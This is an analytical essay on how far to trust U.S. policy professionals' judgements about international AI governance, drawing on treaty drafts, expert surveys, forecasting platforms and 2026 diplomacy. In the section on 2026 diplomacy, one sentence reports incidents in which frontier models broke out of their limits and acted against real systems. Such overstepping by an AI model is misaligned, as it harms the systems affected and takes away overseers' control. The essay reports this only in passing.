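# How Far to Trust Experienced U.S. Policy Professionals on International AI Governance

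## What practitioner judgement contributes to a model of AI governance

Since about 2023, researchers have drafted treaties, inspection schemes and new institutions through which governments could jointly limit or supervise advanced artificial intelligence. These proposals depend on beliefs about what governments would accept and keep to. In Washington, such beliefs often come from policy professionals, or practitioners: people who have worked for years in or close to the U.S. government on foreign, security or technology policy, including former officials and think-tank staff. Researchers tend to encounter their shared view as an informal consensus, meaning agreement learned from conversation, reputation or an open survey, without recorded probabilities, anonymous answers or later scoring.

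People who build on this consensus disagree about how much it is worth as evidence. Some would rely on it because experienced people know things about government that an outsider cannot look up. Others would discount it because experience does not guarantee accurate predictions, and people with similar careers may share the same mistakes. Those who take a middle position would weigh it against formal models and the record of past agreements.

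### Designs, scenarios and games

A model of international AI governance is an explicit account of how states would set, monitor and enforce rules on AI. Many are institutional designs, such as the Commission on Frontier AI and the AI Safety Project, two of the four "idealized models" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Designers usually start from an existing body or treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists borrowings from the civil aviation organisation, the climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and several arms control treaties, and choosing among these precedents already takes judgement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives a more specific design, in which developers who train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing would have to submit to audits, and a network of national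 AI safety institutes could order them to pause.

Six authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that lays out a possible course of events with dates. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario on 9 July 2026. In its announcement, the team calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also "plausible enough to aim for", which is a judgement about politics.

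Game-theoretic models look more objective than practitioner judgement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats an AI pause as a game between a leading country and a follower, each of which can comply or advance in secret. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a country that cheated would catch up faster, leaving the other less time to react, so deterrence would take more monitoring. In the worked example, the pause can no longer hold after 18.9 months.

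The algebra is exact, but Gan assumed the payoffs to each country. Several other inputs, including the follower's six-month lag and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan labels them judgements. The model is meant to test Plan A, yet it uses some inputs from the organisation that wrote the plan.

### Judgement inside two documents

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition under an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs).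 Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Much of the draft is engineering and legal text. But a halt works only if other countries join, and Scher and colleagues write that they "expect other countries to sign on" once those countries understand the risks. They also believe that a coalition led by two worried superpowers could absorb or suppress every other developer, citing the two powers' influence, the promise of security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions for holdouts. A former sanctions official or treaty negotiator might well have a view on each of these grounds. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but claim that leaders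 would act if they understood the danger.

The thresholds rest on judgement too. The drafters write that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, so they picked a cautious figure. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Because the range is so wide, the number in any one draft reflects the drafters' caution at least as much as any measurement.

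A year before the draft treaty, one of its authors co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024), a survey of the tools such a treaty would need. It covers chip registries, inspections, satellite images, tamper-proof hardware and dozens of other ways one country could check on another. The survey draws on published work and discussions with experts, and gives most mechanisms a feasibility rating and a time to design and implement. "High" means that no major technical obstacle is known. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. "Low" covers both very hard engineering and mechanisms that are "particularly politically intractable".

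In the appendix that explains the ratings, Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of them and describe them as preliminary and quick. Every rating also assumes political will on the scale of the U.S. response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call a very optimistic assumption. Inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories, for instance, is rated "High", with a time of less than a year. This means only that the technology would not prevent such monitoring if governments badly wanted it. Readers who skip the appendix could mistake the rating for a forecast that governments would soon let foreign inspectors into their most valuable factories.

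An inspection scheme's chance of working is the chance that governments want it multiplied by the chance that it works if they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 10 percent and 90 percent. The scheme then has a 9 percent chance of working. Engineers can do a good deal to make the 90 percent estimate more reliable. Designers are most likely to turn to policy professionals for the 10 percent estimate, and an error there does the most damage, since doubling that estimate doubles the result.

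### Five kinds of claim

What practitioners tell a designer is of several kinds, and their experience does not bear on all of them equally.

Some practitioner judgement concerns procedure, such as who must sign off, in what order and by what vote. Under the U.S. Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, but presidents conclude many other international agreements without that vote. In September 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on AI guardrails, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A practitioner could explain which legal route such an agreement might take, which agencies would have to clear the text and which committees could withhold funding. Officials deal with these steps repeatedly and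 soon learn when they get one wrong. An outsider can also check much of the practitioner's answer against written rules.

Claims about other governments' aims are harder to check. A common one is that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says that "everybody thinks" this and flatly rejects it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations and introduced them without dramatically slowing innovation. That is relevant, but a government can regulate its own companies strictly and still refuse to agree to limits with a rival.

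Formal models also rely on assumptions about what governments want, sometimes expressed as a single parameter. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". If ψ is above zero, a country that pauses alone loses security for as long as its rival keeps going, and both end up racing. The value of ψ can't be derived mathematically because it depends on what Washington and Beijing want. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes something close to the opposite, that the signatories fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke bases this partly on a statement to that effect signed by leading AI figures in both countries, which is weak evidence of what either government believes. Finke also argues, more convincingly, that states willing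 to negotiate such a treaty would probably share the fear.

Forecasts of events are a third kind. On 26 September 2026, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Anyone could have put a probability on that a month earlier, and we could now check how good the forecast was. Commentary often avoids making forecasts that can be checked this way. Twelve days before the report, the Atlantic Council, a think tank, ran an article under the headline *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), followed by the advice not to count them out either, so no outcome could prove the headline wrong.

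Other claims concern cause and effect in treaty design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which type of agreement would give the first defector the smallest advantage in a two-sided race. It concludes that an agreement built on verification would probably be more stable, because a cheat would struggle to build a large lead, provided that nobody compromises the verification itself. Finke makes a similar causal claim about sovereignty, that the less room an agreement leaves its members to decide for themselves, the more likely one of them is to break it. Having negotiated one treaty does little to settle such claims, because the negotiator never sees how the same treaty would have fared with different terms, but a comparison across many treaties can do more.

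Finally, feasibility claims state whether governments could be brought to adopt and keep a given arrangement. They combine all the other kinds of claim. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A secures China's agreement by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to defeat it in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. The argument combines a claim about the two governments' aims with a forecast of how each would respond.

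Plan A has six authors, who give a 5 to 20 percent probability that it or something like it will happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes to an interview with one of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo. The top of that range is four times the bottom, and people could later disagree about what counts as "something like it," but the estimate is far more specific than most feasibility claims. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. When an estimate is on record as a number, other people can see that it has changed and ask why.

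How far to trust practitioners may depend on the kind of judgement they are making. Someone who knows from long practice how a treaty moves through the Senate has no special access to deliberations in Beijing, and may never have learned how often their predictions came true.

### How to score a forecast

Three terms from the study of forecasting make that last point measurable. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70 percent to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable past cases. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

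Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Here are three forecasts by an imaginary former official, all with the same deadline.

| Invented forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. and China open an AI hotline | 0.9 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
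| The Senate votes on an AI treaty | 0.2 | 0 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| A third country joins the U.S.–China talks | 0.7 | 0 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, for an average score of 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 the official would have got by always forecasting 50 percent. Nearly all of the total comes from the last forecast. If the official had said 40 percent there, the score would have been 0.07. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by.

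The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a good Brier score does not show that the probabilities can be taken at face value, and the same formula explains why. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred treaties a 95 percent chance of lasting ten years, and 85 last. A government that took the forecasts literally would have prepared for five collapses instead of fifteen. Yet the forecaster's score is 0.1375, well below the 0.25 earned by always saying 50 percent, because overconfidence adds only 0.01.

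Good calibration can also mislead. Someone who said 85 percent for every one of those treaties would have been perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which would succeed. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes this point about a rain forecaster who always gives the base rate. A fair test compares a forecaster with that rule. For a base rate b, the rule has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses as its baseline. If one proposed agreement in ten ever gets signed, the rule scores 0.09, and a practitioner who also scores 0.09 has shown only that they know most proposals fail.

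For AI, it is hard to choose the comparable cases. All arms control treaties, all treaties between rivals and all proposals that reached a negotiating table would give different base rates. Finke addressed the narrower and easier question of how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI agreement. Finke based the answer, four months, on how fast a company can build a large data centre, then compared it with the notice periods in 86 existing agreements. It was at the 28th percentile, shorter than most but not unusual.

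An informal consensus is too vague to score. "Nobody in Washington thinks China would sign," for example, gives no probability or date and does not specify what China would be signing. To score it, someone would have to ask each person separately for the probability that, say, the U.S. and Chinese governments will both sign a written limit on training compute before 2029, record the answers, and wait for the outcome.

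## What policy professionals expect of international AI governance, and how 2026 compares

On 30 April 2026, two American think tanks each opened a survey that helps in examining part of this consensus. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked its members and partner institutes how AI would change the international order by 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked people in national security about the risks and uses of advanced AI. Most of CFR's respondents expected international rules to be weak, and most of IST's wanted the United States to seek arms control for AI weapons. Neither set of published findings includes a probability that governments will agree, which is the figure a treaty designer would most want.

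### Weak rules by 2035

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses to the CFR survey, which closed on 16 June. Respondents used a slider to place AI governance in 2035 between a world where all major countries follow common rules with ways to enforce them and one where each runs a competing framework of its own. On the published scale, where 0 is fragmentation and 100 is coherence, more than 80 percent of respondents gave a score in the lower half, just over half gave a score below 30, and the median was 29. The original form used the reverse scale, so a published score of 29 corresponds to 71 on the form.

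People with different forecasts could choose a score of 29, so it can't be read as a probability. One might be sure that the world will have a patchwork of weak rules, while another might see a 29 percent chance of a strong global regime and otherwise expect none. Nobody has defined how to measure coherence in 2035, so there will be no way to tell whether 29 was right.

A later question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, is more precise. Respondents judged how likely it is that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty will be in force that places binding obligations on developing or deploying frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The treaty must also have verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do. People will be able to check whether such a treaty exists, but respondents answered in words,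 from "very unlikely" to "very likely". "Unlikely" may mean 10 percent to one person and 35 percent to another. Brandt and Segal's written summary gives no figure for this question.

They do report the answers to the next question, which asked who would most likely have driven a binding framework if one emerged. A plurality chose a U.S.–China bilateral agreement. A respondent who gave binding rules a 5 percent chance could have picked the same answer, so it doesn't show optimism about such a deal. In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call a U.S.–China agreement "a dim prospect" given the state of relations, but this is their own comment, which no survey question measured.

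CFR listed seven events and asked respondents how much each would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. As many thought the same of a binding treaty, which would do so almost by definition. The same article describes the accident result as more than 70 percent naming an accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents were judging what an accident would do, not how likely one is.

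Respondents were sharply divided over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. About 46 percent expected two or three and 54 percent expected dozens, with only one in ten near the middle of the scale. The share expecting two or three fell with age, from 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 to 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. The gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in groups of 65 and 95 people. In the two younger groups combined, 57 percent expected two or three, so the overall majority expecting dozens depends on how many older people answered.

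The number of AI builders matters to a treaty designer because an agreement among two or three is very different from one that has to bind dozens. Respondents who agree that governance will be weak may expect this for different reasons.

CFR recruited respondents by email from its individual and corporate members and from the institutes in its Council of Councils, an international network. Of those who described themselves, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. Almost three quarters rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent said the same about AI technology. Twelve percent worked mainly in national government and 11 percent in think tanks, while a third worked in private business outside the AI industry. CFR asked about current work but not past posts, so the sample may include many former officials who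 can't be identified. The survey is better evidence of what American foreign policy circles expect than of what people learn from working in government. Fewer people answered the treaty questions, because 119 respondents stopped after the first two sections.

### What national security practitioners want

IST came closer to surveying policy professionals in the sense used here. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 111 respondents, 87 percent of whom serve or have served in the U.S. government. Those with government experience had a median of ten years there. Nearly half of them had worked in the Pentagon, and about a third each in the State Department and the Executive Office of the President. Former under secretaries and retired generals took part.

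The team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). It offered $150 for a completed survey and collected answers until 15 July. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue, and 85 percent of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, supported the survey.

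Asked whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61 percent said yes, 10 percent said no and 17 percent were uncertain. Another 14 people chose "Other", mostly to give conditional support, and some of them doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement. Yet when respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk from AI, international coordination came last. It had the confidence of 44 percent, compared with 79 percent for testing and evaluating models. (The detailed results give 74 percent for testing, but the order is the same.)

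Someone can want an agreement and still doubt that it would achieve much. The 61 percent figure is the share who think Washington should try for one, while the 44 percent figure concerns how well coordination would work. None of the published findings covers how likely Washington and Beijing are to agree on anything. A designer who cited the 61 percent to show that AI arms control is feasible would be treating support for an agreement as a prediction that one can be reached.

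Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons. Ninety-six percent said a human must make any decision to use them, and 89 percent opposed letting AI autonomously control the systems that command them. In their foreword to the report, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, note that U.S. policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions. Near-unanimous support for existing policy is weak evidence of what new commitments governments would accept. In a separate section for 42 people, mostly defence and weapons experts, 72 percent backed confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear systems, such as exchanging information about how each side uses it, while only 26 percent backed relying on informal norms alone.

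Some of the survey's numbers changed as people passed them on. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 33 percent of respondents expect AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the report, 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. The release also reports that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both of the relevant questions, which is about 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample.

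The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* quotes a commentator remarking on how many respondents (70 percent) thought that AI already raises the risk of biological weapons. In the report, 33 percent thought so and another 37 percent expected it within two to three years. Twenty-five people answered that section. Two of these three changes exaggerated agreement, and the third hid how far apart people were. All three appeared within months in the survey organisation's own publicity, and a consensus that someone has only heard about in conversation has had far more chances to be distorted.

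### Probabilities from forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, has put numbers on some of what the two surveys left vague. Its question nearest to a feasibility claim is *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which counts only treaties that control or monitor AI development. In July 2025, the combined forecast was 19 percent by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 40 percent by 2040. Those figures imply about a 14 percent chance of a treaty between 2030 and 2035 if there is none by 2030, and about the same chance between 2035 and 2040 if there is none by 2035. So the users did not expect a treaty to become steadily easier to get as AI grew more powerful.

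The 30 percent for 2035 is close to CFR's 29 percent, but the two figures have only the year in common. The Metaculus forecast also covers a different treaty from the one in CFR's question. CFR's treaty must include verification or enforcement but could leave out both the United States and China. The Metaculus treaty must include both countries, but its text could be much weaker.

In December 2026, Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reported more recent estimates, from a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. TED-AI means AI that outperforms top human experts. The panel gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing would delay it by a year or more, counting both voluntary restraint by companies and action by governments. An international agreement is only one possible cause of such a delay, so on the panel's estimate the chance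 that an agreement produces one is at most 19 percent.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In *Wave 2* (2025), 97 of the 277 experts were research staff at policy think tanks, a larger group than the computer scientists, the economists or the people from industry.

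LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a governance question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2028 and 75 percent by 2034. The post gives one median for all experts, so it doesn't show whether think-tank staff differed from computer scientists. The question is also about governments acting alone, which some could do without a treaty.

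The same wave also asked about the likelihood of a major AI accident. CFR's respondents thought a serious accident would lead to common rules, but CFR did not ask them how likely one was. The median expert in this wave gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, was as likely as not to come by 2035. Multiplying 62 percent by 50 percent gives roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035. This estimate is crude, because the product of two medians need not match any one expert's view, and CFR's "serious" accident could be a smaller event. If common rules depend on an accident of the size in this survey, they probably won't arrive by 2035.

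The practitioners and LEAP's experts may have similar estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Most IST respondents put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 below 10 percent, commonly between 1 and 5 percent, although a quarter put it at 10 percent or higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figure for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 as 2 percent. However, LEAP's definition requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about eighty times the IST threshold.

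### The diplomacy of 2026

On 12 June, two days after the wave closed, the U.S. government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as fulfilling the LEAP forecast, because the question was about initial release and Anthropic had already released both models. The directive would have counted only if the forecast were loosely remembered as "a 50 percent chance that a government restricts an AI model." Panellists who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments tend to regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it, and the directive fits that argument.

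It was also one government acting alone and dividing users by nationality. On CFR's slider, that belongs nearer the fragmented end.

In July and August, several incidents came to light in which frontier models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. IST's survey had already closed, and Tkeshelashvili said the incidents would have influenced its results. The U.S.–China channel for AI incidents that ABC News reported followed in September, and Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI. CFR's respondents would have predicted this sequence of an incident followed by more cooperation, but it does not establish that the incidents caused the talks. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a domestic parallel, a U.S. executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which it attributes to a cybersecurity scare.

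Also in September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it as voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord binds no government, though audits could one day help verify an international agreement.

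Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

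Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks contain no such agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The agreement Bessent described is close to the point on which IST's respondents agreed most. For Washington at least, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would require little change, because that is already its policy.

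Neither CFR nor Metaculus would count any of this as a treaty. 2026 therefore supports those who expected weak governance, but only slightly, because a treaty that entered into force in 2034 might well have had only talks and voluntary pledges behind it eight years earlier. Brandt and Segal called the prospect dim, citing the state of U.S.–China relations. The meetings count slightly against this, since relations were good enough for two rounds of talks on AI by November. How much the talks change the odds depends on how often such talks have led to binding agreements in the past.

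### Which forecasts have a score

Few of these expectations can be scored yet, and some never will be.

| Expectation | Where it comes from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of AI governance in 2035: median 29 of 100 | Brandt and Segal | Nobody has defined a measure to score it by |
| Binding multilateral treaty with verification by 2035 | CFR | Open; answers in words, so no Brier score |
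| U.S. should seek arms control for AI weapons: 61 percent | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | A preference, with nothing to score |
| U.S.–China AI treaty by 2030: 19 percent | Metaculus | Open |
| U.S., UK or EU restricts an AI release by 2030: 50 percent | Forecasting Research Institute | Open; the June directive did not count |

Only one treaty forecast has a result. The part of the Metaculus question with a 2025 deadline closed as "no" on 1 January 2025. This was easy to predict, since the question had opened less than ten months earlier.

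A single result in 2030 will not settle much either. If there is no U.S.–China treaty by then, forecasts of 19 percent and 5 percent will have Brier scores of 0.036 and 0.0025. If there is a treaty, the scores will be 0.66 and 0.90.

The surveys could have included more forecasts that can now be checked. In May 2026, IST or CFR could have asked respondents how likely it was that the United States and China would announce a government dialogue on AI before October, that a named group of countries would sign a joint text by December, or that Trump and Xi would issue a written statement on military AI. Each question would have an answer today, which would provide a first, small record of how well experienced people predict AI diplomacy.

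### A faster technology than forecasters expected

Forecasts about AI technology already have a track record, and forecasts about governance depend on them. A practitioner who thinks dangerous AI is twenty years away will expect governments to feel less pressure and have more time than one who thinks it is two years away.

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups' predictions against about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were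 lower. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to examine, so they are not a random sample, but most of the misses were underestimates.

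The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the 60 percent forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, the same as if the solution had come fourteen years later. The score doesn't account for how early something happens, which may matter most to a negotiator who needs years to draft a treaty.

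Asking superforecasters about AI governance instead of policy professionals would bring in a different weakness. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, and a question about an AI treaty is partly geopolitical. But it also depends on how fast AI advances, and in Todd's results their record on that over these 18 months was among the worst.

The median forecast among IST's practitioners was 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 2038 for AI that significantly surpasses humans. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but other forecasters have since changed theirs. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. By November, experts expected superintelligent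 AI perhaps as soon as 2027, according to the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Several of IST's respondents had volunteered in the spring that their own forecasts had shortened in recent months.

It isn't clear which way faster progress should move a treaty forecast. Both optimists and pessimists on LEAP's panel wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which would support forecasts of weak rules in 2035. Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could happen, and faster progress might bring those disasters sooner. A practitioner who answered CFR in May expecting human-level AI in the early 2030s, and who now expects it in 2027 or 2028, could reasonably revise their answers in either direction, and their May answers are already out of date as evidence of what they believe now.

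## The case for relying on experienced practitioners

The case for relying on practitioners starts with knowledge that people acquire by working in government and rarely write down, such as which agencies have to approve a text before a U.S. delegation can offer it. A practitioner can know this and still be years wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. A modeller who doesn't know it may misjudge what governments can do. There is also evidence that experienced analysts can forecast foreign events well. And since practitioners carry out policy, their beliefs affect what a government will try.

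### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying professionals with good intuition, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how often professional intuition fails. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

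Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Sick infants show early signs of infection, and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse's suspicion was right. Some nurses could detect life-threatening infections before the tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and listed the cues they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A trader predicting the price of a single share has no such cues, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Experience can make the trader more confident but no more skilled, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

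A former negotiator who says that a clause "won't clear" may, like the nurses, be right for reasons that are hard to put into words. A designer who dismisses the remark because nothing in print supports it could lose useful information. Asking the negotiator what the last few failed clauses had in common might bring out some of it.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions can be applied to the five kinds of claim that designers ask practitioners about, although the two do not discuss diplomats. Claims about procedure meet the conditions best, since the rules are fairly stable and officials soon discover their mistakes. Many claims about routine bargaining meet them too. Negotiators constantly have to guess whether their counterpart has the authority to agree, or will raise trade regardless of the agenda, and they often learn the answer before the talks end.

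This skill covers only part of what designers want to know about other governments' aims. A diplomat may be good at judging what a Chinese delegation wants from a meeting, but nobody has had comparable practice at judging whether China's leaders would stop developing frontier AI, because nobody has seen them face that choice.

The reliability of a forecast depends a lot on how far ahead it reaches. Kahneman and Klein write that intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgements, but that feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. They consider long-term political forecasting close to impossible, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Practitioners get even less feedback on claims about cause and effect in treaty design, since a treaty can take years to fail.

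A feasibility claim combines all of these, so a practitioner may be skilled at one part of it and guessing at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the professionals' skill ends. A designer can help by asking about each part separately.

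Supporters of reliance can also point out that simple statistical rules, a common substitute for expert judgement, are not available for international AI treaties. Such rules often beat professionals where cues are weak. But according to Kahneman and Klein, building one takes a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change soon, and international AI treaties offer neither.

### Who was in the room in Geneva

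The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that a senior U.S. official had told reporters beforehand that the talks would be an exchange of views on technical risks and would not focus on particular deliverables. The talks produced no agreement. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that American officials had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, while Chinese officials had objected to U.S. "restrictions and pressure".

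The U.S. government had not been seeking an agreement, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether the two governments could reach one. An outside modeller who treats the two countries as players in a game might instead record this as a failed attempt to cooperate, and adjust the payoffs to make them fiercer rivals.

Practitioners paid more attention to the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe a similar mismatch and say it let the discussion drift into politics and trade. On this account, the meeting was a poor test of whether the two sides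 shared an interest in safety. A model in which each country only chooses whether to restrain its AI would leave out both the choice of delegates and the export controls.

Neither government put a technical agency in charge of the U.S.-China talks on AI. The Chinese co-chair ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Chinese readout on Geopolitechs. The American leads came from the National Security Council and the State Department. However, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator alongside the diplomats.

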